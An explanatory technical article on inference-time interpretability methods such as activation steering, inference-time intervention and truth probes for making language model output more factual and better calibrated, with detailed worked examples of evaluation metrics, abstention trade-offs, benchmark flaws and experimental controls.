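# Using interpretability findings to make generated text more factual, better calibrated and easier to control at inference time

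## What these methods change in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. It computes a probability for every piece that could come next, based on the text so far. The software that runs the model picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Training sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that govern this computation, and they normally stay fixed afterward. Interpretability researchers study what happens between input and output, and they have located parts of the computation that carry information about whether a statement is true, how likely an answer is to be right, or what tone the text has. A growing group of methods uses these findings to alter the computation while the model is generating text, without changing the weights. These are called inference-time methods because running a trained model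 is called inference.

*From Understanding to Utilization* (Luo and Specia, 2024), a survey of explainability research, describes explainability as a way to build fast inference-time techniques that "improve generation models' factuality, calibration, and controllability" and bring the text closer to human preference. Factuality is how well the text agrees with the facts. It is often confused with faithfulness, which is how well the text agrees with a supplied document, whether or not the document is right. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Controllability is how well a user or operator can set one property of the text, such as its tone, without changing the others.

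Luo and Specia discuss two cases under "human preference". The first is reducing hallucination, meaning generated content that has no basis in the facts or the training data, with few resources. Their example is inference-time intervention (ITI), which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads in a direction associated with truth. They valued it because it needs few resources and an operator can adjust it. The second case, under the heading "Ethical Alignment", is social bias. They describe work in which researchers traced a model's unequal treatment of demographic groups to individual neurons and suppressed those neurons, without needing a new dataset or training run. The survey therefore uses "human preference" rather narrowly, and neither case addresses calibration. The field has grown considerably since. Of the 116 works reviewed in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination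 in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), 48 act on internal states, and 29 of those date from 2026, although the count partly reflects the review's emphasis on steering.

### From one token to the next

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model has written "The capital of Australia is". The model gives "Sydney" a higher probability than "Canberra" as the next word, even though a suitable test can recover "Canberra" from its internal states.

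The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It replaces each token with an embedding, a learned vector of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer of the network adds its output. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step at layer $\ell$ as

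$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{FFN}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after the layer, the first increment comes from the layer's attention heads and the second from its feed-forward network. Because each step is an addition, a later layer can undo the work of an earlier one only by adding something that cancels it. Any vector that a part of the model computes for one token along the way is an activation, and one complete run through the layers is a forward pass.

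An attention head assigns weights to the current token and the earlier ones, and copies information from them to the current position in proportion to those weights. A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that components pass information to each other only through the residual stream, so whatever the model has computed about "Australia" can affect the word after "is" only if an attention head carries it there.

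Luo and Specia describe feed-forward layers as somewhat like a memory in which certain patterns in the text activate certain entries, and each entry makes certain words more likely in the output. Part of the evidence comes from causal tracing. Researchers corrupt the input until the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore one internal state at a time from a run on the original input to see which ones bring the answer back. For factual statements, the states that did so were mostly in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where the feed-forward contribution was largest. Attention at the last token of the prompt also mattered. In the example, feed-forward layers would add facts about the country at the token "Australia", and attention heads would later move the relevant fact to "is".

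After the last layer the model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which holds one row for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, one score for each candidate next token, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\leq t}) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

If a model asked for the capital of Australia scores "Sydney" at 12.0, "Canberra" at 11.5 and everything else far lower, "Sydney" gets a probability of about 62% and "Canberra" about 38%, because softmax exponentiates the scores and makes the odds $e^{0.5}$ to 1. Any change earlier in the model that raises "Canberra" by one point relative to "Sydney" reverses those probabilities. This is why a model can contain the correct fact and still favor the wrong answer.

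The software then picks the most probable token or samples one according to the probabilities, and adds it to the input for the next step. If it picks "Sydney", the rest of the answer has to continue from "Sydney". To save computation, the model also stores keys and values, the vectors that heads use to look up earlier tokens. Huang points out that an edit to the computation lasts beyond the token where it is made only if it changes a key or value that later steps will use.

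### Four places to act

The plainest intervention changes activations directly, and researchers call it steering. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, write it as

$$v \leftarrow v + \alpha d$$

where $v$ is an activation, $d$ a fixed direction called a steering vector, and $\alpha$ a number that sets the strength. They tried the addition at individual heads, at the output of a whole attention block, at the output of a feed-forward layer and in the residual stream itself. For the Australian question, $d$ might be the average difference between activations on true answers and activations on false ones. The hope is that moving the state at "is" along $d$ lifts "Canberra" above "Sydney".

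A method can also change the attention weights, so that the current token draws more from some earlier tokens and less from others, without changing the information those tokens provide. This is useful when the prompt contains a passage that the answer should be based on.

Finer edits turn up, turn down or switch off single neurons, which are the units of a feed-forward layer, or features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that breaks an activation into a few active features, each with its own direction and often a meaning people can name. The edits to bias neurons in Luo and Specia's second case are of this kind.

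The last thing these methods can change is the token scores, which the model computes after its final layer. Some methods make two predictions for the same position, for instance without and then with a supplied document, or from an early layer and then from the final one, and favour tokens that are more likely in the second prediction than in the first. Interpretability findings inform the choice of which predictions to compare.

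Huang's overview of the field also includes interventions on the evidence in the prompt, the claims in a finished draft, and the decision whether to answer. Search engines and fact-checking passes work at these points without any knowledge of the model's internals, so they are natural competitors to the methods above.

### Three ways to get the capital wrong

The same wrong word can have different causes, which call for different repairs. The model may lack the fact altogether, which is unlikely for Canberra but common for, say, the seat of a small rural district. Simhi and colleagues state that steering vectors add no new knowledge to the model. Steering it away from "Sydney" might therefore just as well produce "Melbourne". According to *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), these errors need an external source of knowledge, and better prompting does little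 for them. An internal change can at most help the model decline the question.

The more hopeful case is a fact that the model holds but does not express. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this hidden knowledge. They put about 1,700 questions to three open models, sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and scored the answers both by the model's output probabilities and by a probe, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal states. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right one scores higher. A method that scores "Canberra" above "Melbourne" and "Perth" but below "Sydney" gets two thirds. The probe beat the best output-based score by 40% on average in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above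 every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts, so a method that only picks among sampled answers could not recover it.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied the same gap without looking at internal states. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it in its original Wikipedia context, and as known only if the model can also answer four separate questions about it. On 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% but failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they had to answer directly. Even strong models therefore have much room to improve, at least on the fairly prominent facts that Wikipedia contains. Steering is only one method that might help. In models built for step-by-step reasoning, generating intermediate text before the answer recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that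 direct answering missed, though it took considerably more computation. Sometimes rewording the question is enough. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses this as a test, counting knowledge as already accessible if another phrasing brings out the right answer.

It is also unclear how hidden such knowledge is. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) traced yes-or-no verdicts through the network and found that the correct verdict usually reached the logits and was lost only when those scores were converted into an answer. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the direction used to produce the output had 75% of the best probe's separating power, and at 4 billion parameters the two were indistinguishable. Where the correct verdict does reach the logits, correcting the token scores may work as well as intervening in the middle layers.

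Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, made the most direct comparison of how well steering corrects errors on facts a model knows and on facts it doesn't. They sampled six answers per question and treated a fact as known if all six were right and as unknown if all six were wrong. For the known facts, they collected errors that other prompts provoked, including prompts that explicitly asked for accuracy. Steering 48 attention heads corrected about 13–21% of the errors on known facts and about 5–7% of those on unknown ones, across three models on the quiz dataset TriviaQA.

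The gap is consistent and supports the view that steering mostly draws out knowledge the model already has. It isn't proof, because the same comparison is used to validate the sorting of facts into known and unknown, on the assumption that steering needs prior knowledge. The model may have known some of the "unknown" facts; given the 9% in *Inside-Out*, repeated wrong answers are weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. Steering also left roughly four in five errors on known facts uncorrected. Under realistic prompts, Llama-3.1-8B erred on about 5% of the questions it could otherwise answer, or some 3.4% of the whole set. Steering corrected about a sixth of those errors, or around 0.5% of all questions.

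In the remaining failure, the model ignores a document the user supplied. For example, the user pastes in a passage that names Canberra as the capital, and the model still writes "Sydney" from memory. An internal change can help here because the answer is in the prompt and attention heads can carry it forward. But the change cannot establish whether the document is accurate or current. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues used a passage that falsely stated that a human diploid cell has 2 chromosomes, so the answer "46" is true but unfaithful to the passage. An official handbook from 1920 would correctly give Melbourne as the seat of the federal government at the time. "Melbourne" is the right answer if the user wants to know what the handbook contains, but the wrong one if the user is planning a visit to parliament. Huang notes that if a passage contains a wrong date, a method that rewards whatever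 the passage contributes may promote that date, increasing both faithfulness and factual error.

### What stays fixed, and who can make the change

Fine-tuning, the usual way to correct a model's behaviour, trains the model further on new examples, which changes its weights. Prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches and recommends changing the weights when the new behaviour should be broad and lasting, and steering when it should be conditional or temporary. The comparison is a qualitative synthesis of earlier results, and the paper describes its ratings as indicative.

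Permanent weight editing is more like steering than fine-tuning is, because it also starts from interpretability. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT use causal tracing to find where the model stores a fact and then rewrite the weights there. An edit that links "Australia" to "Canberra" affects every later request until someone restores the old weights. A steering vector affects new text only while the software is adding it, so an operator can apply it to one request and not the next.

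Methods that leave a model's weights fixed can still require preparation. Huang distinguishes methods that use existing components as they are, methods that need statistics or thresholds from calibration examples, and methods that fit an additional probe or controller. ITI is in the last group because it needs probes trained on labelled answers, although it never updates the model.

The larger obstacle is access, because changing activations, attention weights or neurons requires a person to run the model's weights on a machine they control and attach hooks, points in the code where software can read and overwrite intermediate values. Methods that compare predictions with and without a document need only the logits, while those that compare layers also need intermediate values from inside the model. Retrieval and draft revision work through an ordinary text interface. Calderon and colleagues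 designed their tests around text alone because companies that sell access to closed models don't release the weights. Without the weights, most users can't steer these models, although the provider could.

The experiments by Gekhman and by both Simhi teams used open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Calderon and colleagues found that, in the open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts the model had failed to encode fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Missing knowledge, which steering cannot repair, is therefore most common in the small models that outside researchers find easiest to steer.

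## Choosing the measures before intervening

After an intervention on the question about Australia's capital, the model may switch from "Sydney" to "Canberra", decline to answer, or keep "Sydney" with less confidence. It may also get this question right but start to miss others it used to answer correctly. A single accuracy figure does not separate these outcomes, and a researcher who picks the measure after seeing the results can usually find one that improved.

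### Truth and informativeness

Evaluations of ITI and many later methods use TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on topics about which some people hold false beliefs, such as whether cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. This includes "No comment" and true but irrelevant remarks, so a model could score 100% by answering "No comment" to every question. The paper therefore also measures whether an answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty the question raised. A human participant gave 94% true answers and 87% that were both true and informative. The best model at the time, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, scored 58% and 21%.

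The joint score equals the share of true answers minus the share that are true but uninformative, so it can rise while truth falls. Suppose a model gives 60 true answers to 100 questions, and 30 of them are "No comment". Its joint score is 30%. After an intervention, it gives 55 true answers, and only 5 of them are "No comment". The joint score rises to 50%, but the number of false answers also rises, from 40 to 45. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports a real case in which comparing layers raised a model's joint score from 31.7% to 49.1% while truth fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and readers can judge this only if a paper reports truth, informativeness and the joint score.

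Many researchers use the cheaper multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA. In the original version, the model assigns a probability to each reference answer separately, and the score is the share of probability that falls on the true ones. Others show the model all the options and ask it to pick one, which makes test-taking tricks possible. Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% without seeing the question. Several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker could discard them and choose the odd one out. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. Models scored about the same on both versions, which suggests that few had been exploiting the flaw.

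The revision removed those tricks but left differences in style. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on the answer pairs without their questions, and it picked the true answer in 83% of held-out pairs. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) reached 68.9% with six surface features, including length, hedging and the number of negations. Negation mattered most, and they acknowledge that part of its effect is legitimate, because the correct answer to a question about a misconception is often "no".

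Neither result shows that models use these cues when they take the test normally. The cues threaten steering more directly, because if the true answers behind a steering vector contain more negations than the false ones, the vector may partly encode denial. It could then raise the TruthfulQA score without making "Canberra" any more likely. Namjoo and colleagues released 476 of the 790 pairs as a subset on which their six features do little better than chance. HaluEval, another common benchmark, has a cruder fault in its question-answering part, where hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3.

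A model's choice among given answers may also be a poor predictor of what it will write. On hard mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues compared a model's free answers with the options it rated most probable. The two methods' verdicts on whether the model was right agreed at only 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The mismatch is probably smaller for short facts, which don't need written working, but studies that aim to change generated text should still score that text directly.

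### Current tests for short and long answers

The usual test for short answers is now SimpleQA or its cleaned-up successor. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that each have a single answer. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) removed duplicates and faulty labels and kept 1,000 questions. A language model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted, grading only the direct answer. If the question asks for Australia's capital, "Canberra, founded in 1850" is marked correct despite the wrong date, although it would be untruthful by TruthfulQA's definition. "Probably Sydney, but I'm not sure" is marked incorrect, and a list of possible capitals with no final choice is marked not attempted.

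These questions may be too obscure for many steering experiments. Haas and colleagues deliberately kept questions that strong models had missed, and the two weakest models they compared got about 10% right. An open model with eight billion parameters would probably make most of its errors because it lacks the facts, which steering cannot supply. Older question sets such as TriviaQA no longer distinguish between the strongest models but can still be useful for smaller ones.

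SimpleQA leaves open whether gains on short answers carry over to long ones. FActScore splits a long answer into atomic facts and checks each against a knowledge source. Huang warns that a model can raise the supported fraction by dropping difficult statements. If a model goes from 14 supported claims out of 20 to 7 out of 8, the fraction rises from 70% to 88%, but the number of supported claims falls by half. LongFact-style evaluations, which check claims with a search engine, can also count the supported facts in an answer.

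When the user supplies a document, the relevant measure is faithfulness to that document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) measures this separately from memory. Its grounding test measures whether a long response stays within a given document, while its parametric test requires the model to supply facts without a document or search tool. Scores on the two tests can move in opposite directions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the parametric test but 5 points lower on grounding.

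### Calibration and ranking

The confidence that researchers check for calibration may be the probability of the generated answer, a percentage the model writes out, or the output of a probe, and the choice can change the result. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights it by the number of answers there:

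$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.9 confidence and gets 70 right, and gives another 100 at 0.6 confidence and gets 55 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.125.

A perfect ECE is easy to get. The model was right on 125 of 200 answers, so if it reported 0.625 every time its ECE would be zero, and a user would have no idea which answers to trust. The Brier score is harder to satisfy in this way. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

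$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The example's score is 0.25, the same as the model would get by reporting 0.5 for everything. Reporting 0.625 every time would lower the score to 0.234. If the model reported 0.70 for the first group and 0.55 for the second, it would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.229, which is slightly better because those numbers also separate stronger answers from weaker ones.

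AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only that separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. The example has 125 × 75 = 9,375 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 3,150 pairs and the two tie in 4,575, so the AUROC is 0.58.

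Replacing the confidence values 0.9 and 0.6 with 0.70 and 0.55 removes the calibration error but leaves the AUROC at 0.58, because the order of the answers stays the same. Conversely, a model that reported 0.99 for every right answer and 0.98 for every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC, but its ECE would be about 0.36 with the same 125 right answers and both values in one bin. A system that declines its least certain answers needs good ranking, since its operator can set the threshold anywhere, but good calibration is necessary when a person reads "I am 90% sure".

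Interventions aimed at factuality can also disturb a model's calibration. If steering raises the logit of whichever answer the model already favors, confidence rises on wrong answers too. Researchers should measure calibration again after the intervention, using the same confidence bins, even if they only meant to change the answers.

### Declining to answer

When a model may decline, it has two error rates. Huang separates coverage, the share of questions the model answers, from the error among answered questions and the error among all questions. They are related by

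$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{all}} = \frac{\text{answered}}{\text{all}} \times \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{answered}}$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. An intervention lets it decline 300 of the questions, and it gets 140 of the other 700 wrong. The last column shows what would happen if it declined 300 questions at random.

| | Answers everything | Declines 300 by confidence | Declines 300 at random |
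|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 560 | 490 |
| Wrong | 300 | 140 | 210 |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Error among answered | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Error among all | 30% | 14% | 21% |

Both error rates fall, but the user also loses 140 right answers, and no wrong answer has been corrected. Even declining questions at random cuts the error rate among all questions from 30% to 21%, so a drop in that rate doesn't show that the model is declining the questions it is likely to get wrong. The error rate among answered questions is better evidence, but it can also mislead if one method declines far more often than another. Huang recommends comparing methods at matched coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered, where the task permits.

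In this example, declining is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 0.875 times as much harm as a right answer does good, because the user loses 140 right answers but avoids 160 wrong ones. This is usually the case for questions about drug doses, but may not be for a pub quiz. If the test includes questions that have no answer, or that a supplied document doesn't settle, declining them is correct and should be counted separately.

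The results on SimpleQA Verified show how much a combined score can hide. Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right. GPT-4o attempted 97.0% and got 35.5% of those right. Of all questions, GPT-4o answered about 63% wrongly and Claude Opus 4 about 16%. Yet GPT-4o ranked higher on the benchmark's main score, F1, by 34.9 to 28.3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share right among all questions, $q$, and the share right among those attempted. With coverage $C$ it simplifies to

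$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1 + C}$$

Attempting one more question therefore raises F1 whenever the chance of answering correctly exceeds half the current F1. For Claude Opus 4, that threshold is about 14%. An intervention that only makes a model guess more often can thus appear to improve factuality.

### Counting repairs and damage

The most informative way to measure an intervention is to ask the model the same questions with and without it and record how each answer changes. For example, a model might answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without steering. If steering corrects 80 of the 400 wrong answers but makes 30 of the 600 right answers wrong, the repair rate is 80/400, or 20%, and the harm rate is 30/600, or 5%. Accuracy rises from 60% to 65%.

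A method that repaired 250 answers and spoiled 200 would have the same net gain, but few operators would want it. The two rates also help to predict what the method would do to a different model. If $a$ is the accuracy before the intervention, then

$$\text{net gain} = (1 - a) \times \text{repair rate} - a \times \text{harm rate}$$

At 60% accuracy, the rates above give a gain of 5 points. At 90% they give a loss of 2.5 points, because there are fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil. The break-even point is 80%. Real rates will differ between models, but when errors are rare, even a low harm rate can outweigh the repairs. In the HACK experiments, Llama made errors on 5% of known facts, and steering corrected about a sixth of them. A harm rate of 0.9% on the other 95% would cancel that gain.

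Pairing also reduces statistical noise. If both conditions use the same 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error on the 5-point gain is about 2 points, compared with about 4 if each condition uses a separate random set of 1,000. Both conditions should also use the same decoding settings. If the model samples its tokens, some answers will change between runs even without the intervention, and running the unchanged model twice shows how many. Answers that change to "I don't know" should be counted separately, split by whether the original answer was right or wrong, so that withholding wrong answers isn't mistaken for correcting them.

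### Controls

Steering can change an answer simply by disturbing the computation, even if the steering vector carries no information about truth. In the running example, "Sydney" leads "Canberra" by only half a logit, so a push in almost any direction might reverse them. Researchers can check this by adding random vectors of the same length as the steering vector, at the same layers and tokens. If random vectors repair 50 of the 400 wrong answers on average, and the steering vector repairs 80, only the extra 30 count as evidence for the direction. Results can vary between random vectors, so researchers need to test several and measure harm rates as well as repair rates. Huang also describes a study that pushed the model's verdicts both from false to true and from true to false, which is stronger evidence than a push one way.

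The simplest baseline for a steering vector is a plain prompt that tells the model to answer carefully and avoid common misconceptions. Prompting needs no access to the model's internals, so if it does as well as steering, most users have no reason to steer. The comparison should also measure informativeness, because Lin and colleagues found that different prompts had a large effect on how often GPT-3's answers were truthful, but not on how often they were both truthful and informative.

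The test questions should also cover topics that were not used to build the intervention. Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA for models that had seen none of its questions, and they warned that scores from models given examples from the test would probably overstate their truthfulness elsewhere. ITI, however, trains its probes on TruthfulQA. Splitting the questions at random keeps exact duplicates out of the test, but questions about the same superstition or written in the same style can still appear in both the training and test sets. It is safer to find the direction on some topics, choose the intervention's strength on others, and test on a third group, ideally from a different dataset.

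A general capability test shows what else the edit damaged. It should include tasks unrelated to truth, such as arithmetic or following instructions, and a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text. Huang reports that ITI raised a seven-billion-parameter model's cross-entropy on web text from 2.16 to 2.41, so the geometric mean of the probability it gave the actual next token fell by about 22%. Testing at several strengths is more useful than testing at one, since it shows how much factual gain an operator can get for a given loss elsewhere.

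Most of these scores come from an automatic judge, which needs to be checked against human judgments. Lin and colleagues trained a judge that matched human verdicts on truth 90–96% of the time for models it had not seen. Judges are much more accurate when given a reference answer. On mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues found that a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the reference agreed almost perfectly with the true grades (0.97), while a 671-billion-parameter model without it reached 0.72. On science and general-knowledge questions, more than 80% of the errors made by judges without a reference were wrong answers marked as correct. Longer responses are harder to judge, even with detailed references. When the judge that Cheng and colleagues used for image questions reported a contradiction, human annotators agreed only 63% of the time.

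A judge whose error rate changes with the intervention can show a gain where there is none, while a constant error rate mostly makes real differences harder to detect. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong both before and after steering, but the steered answers sound more assured, so the judge accepts 30% of the wrong ones instead of 20%. If it accepts every right answer in both conditions, measured accuracy rises from 68% to 72%, nearly as large a gain as the real 5-point one above. To detect this, researchers should have people grade a sample of answers from both conditions without knowing which is which, then compute the judge's error rate separately for each condition.

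## Reading truth and confidence from internal states

For an intervention to favor "Canberra" over "Sydney" because that answer is correct, something inside the model must separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers look for that signal with a probe, a classifier that reduces an activation of several thousand numbers to one score. An operator can use the probe to flag an answer or to choose a direction for steering. Building a probe is now routine, but researchers still disagree about what the score measures.

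### Building a probe

Training a probe requires labelled examples, which researchers can get in two ways. They can run the model over statements whose truth they already know, which trains the probe to judge whether a text is true, whoever wrote it. Or they can grade the model's own answers to questions, which trains the probe to predict whether this particular model gets a question right, and that also depends on how hard the question is. The choice of false examples also affects what the probe learns. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, made most of their false statements by taking a fact from a table and swapping in the value from another row at random. For capitals, this method would mostly produce statements like "The capital of Australia is Nairobi", and a probe trained to reject those may still accept a more plausible error, such as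 Sydney.

The researcher then chooses a token and a layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, took activations from the residual stream at the full stop that ends each statement, because attention lets that position draw on everything before it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found experimental support for this choice. They asked a model whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true, and replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from a run about Toronto. The verdict moved toward "TRUE" when they replaced activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement, or at the last position in the prompt, just before the model's verdict. They concluded that the activations at the end of the statement probably represent its truth. When they used the last word instead of the full stop, the largest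 differences between activations sometimes reflected only which country the statement named.

No layer is best for every task. The usual solution is a sweep, as in *LUMOS* (2026), which trains a probe at each layer and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on a separate development set. Fitting the probe is the simplest part. For an activation $h$, Poulis and colleagues compute

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot (h - \mu)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

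where $\mu$ is the average activation in the training set. Logistic regression searches for the direction $w$ that gives true examples high probabilities and false ones low probabilities. This $w$ is what the literature calls a truth direction. In a model with eight billion parameters an activation has about 4,000 numbers, so with a few hundred examples some direction will separate the labels by luck. Researchers limit this by penalising large weights, and they can check for it by shuffling the labels. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier labelled 86.4% of its training statements correctly with the real labels, but only 62.5% after shuffling.

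A simpler option is to subtract the average activation of the false examples from the average of the true ones. Marks and Tegmark explain why the resulting direction can differ from $w$. Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Truth raises the first, while sentence length raises both equally. The best classifier subtracts the second number from the first, because length then cancels out. But steering along the classifier's direction also lowers the second number, which truth doesn't affect. The difference of averages points along the first number alone, as long as true and false examples have the same average length. In the larger models they tested, the simpler probes classified about as well as logistic regression, and their directions had more influence on what the model wrote.

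The probe must then be tested on topics absent from its training data. For each of six topics, Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on the other five and tested it on the one left out.

Even a probe that passes this test may give poor probabilities. When Azaria and Mitchell applied their classifier to sentences the model had written itself, it accepted about 70% of them, although human judges accepted only 48.6%. They used 30% of the sentences to find a better cut-off, which for the best layer was about 0.88 instead of 0.5. Accuracy was 64% on all the sentences with the old cut-off and 71% on the remaining ones with the new one. A fuller correction fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, on held-out examples and replaces the probe's raw score $s$ with

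$$p = \sigma(a s + b)$$

A raw score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. If held-out answers with that score are right only 60% of the time, values such as $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.6$ lower the probability to 0.60. The AUROC does not change as long as $a$ is positive. The correction may not hold for a new topic, where the share of right answers at a given score can differ.

### Early evidence for an internal signal

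Azaria and Mitchell's dataset has 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. Their classifier, a small neural network, averaged 71% accuracy on unseen topics for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, two open models from Meta, when it used the best of five layers. For Llama 2, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. The same classifier reached only 54% with sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model. The wording alone was therefore not enough to tell true statements from false ones, although BERT also knows fewer facts.

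Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, asked whether a probe needs labels at all. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". It subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the final word alone cannot tell the two apart. It then trains a probe to assign each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", by minimising

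$$L = \bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises pairs whose probabilities do not add up to 1, and the second penalises uncertainty. For the question of whether Canberra is Australia's capital, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Giving both texts 0.5 would reduce the first term to 0, but the second would raise the loss to 0.25.

Over ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias toward one option, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. On GPT-J, the only model with the left-to-right design of today's chat models, CCS reached 61.7% and logistic regression 78.1%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting prompts with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from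 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on its activations stayed above 82%. This was early evidence that the correct answer can be read from a model's internal states even when its output is wrong.

Truth is not the only property that satisfies the CCS loss. If every question came with a friend's guess, "agrees with the friend" would also hold for exactly one of the two texts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the texts and then relies on the assumption that the next most prominent one is knowledge. CCS also does not determine which end of its scale means "yes". Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so their evaluation used labels for that step.

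Marks and Tegmark returned to using labels, but only for simple, uncontroversial statements that a model should be able to judge easily. They used Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. When they plotted the activations along the directions of greatest variation, true and false statements formed visibly separate clusters in the two larger models. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were over 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. This result is one of the better arguments for a general truth signal, because the two sets of statements have almost nothing in common except that each contains true and false ones.

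### Predicting whether the model will be right

Confidence is a different target from truth because it concerns the model's own answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied two versions of it in models with up to 52 billion parameters. To measure P(True), they showed the model one of its own answers and took the probability it assigned to that answer being true. This worked better when the prompt also included several other answers sampled from the model. For P(IK), short for "I know", they trained an extra output on the model to predict from the question alone how often its answers would be right. They describe this training as fine-tuning, so P(IK) is not strictly a probe on a fixed model.

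After training on TriviaQA, P(IK) still partly predicted which arithmetic, coding and story-completion tasks the model would get right, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on those tasks. It rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question. Much of the score probably reflects how hard a question is for any model, but some of it seems specific to the model being tested. Kadavath and colleagues compared two equally capable models trained on different data and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, though the effect was small.

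The choice of token also matters here. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Orgad and colleagues found that signals of error are concentrated at the answer tokens. If the model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney, a large city on the east coast", the probe is best applied at "Sydney", since the rest of the sentence is true of Sydney. This requires software that can locate the answer in the text.

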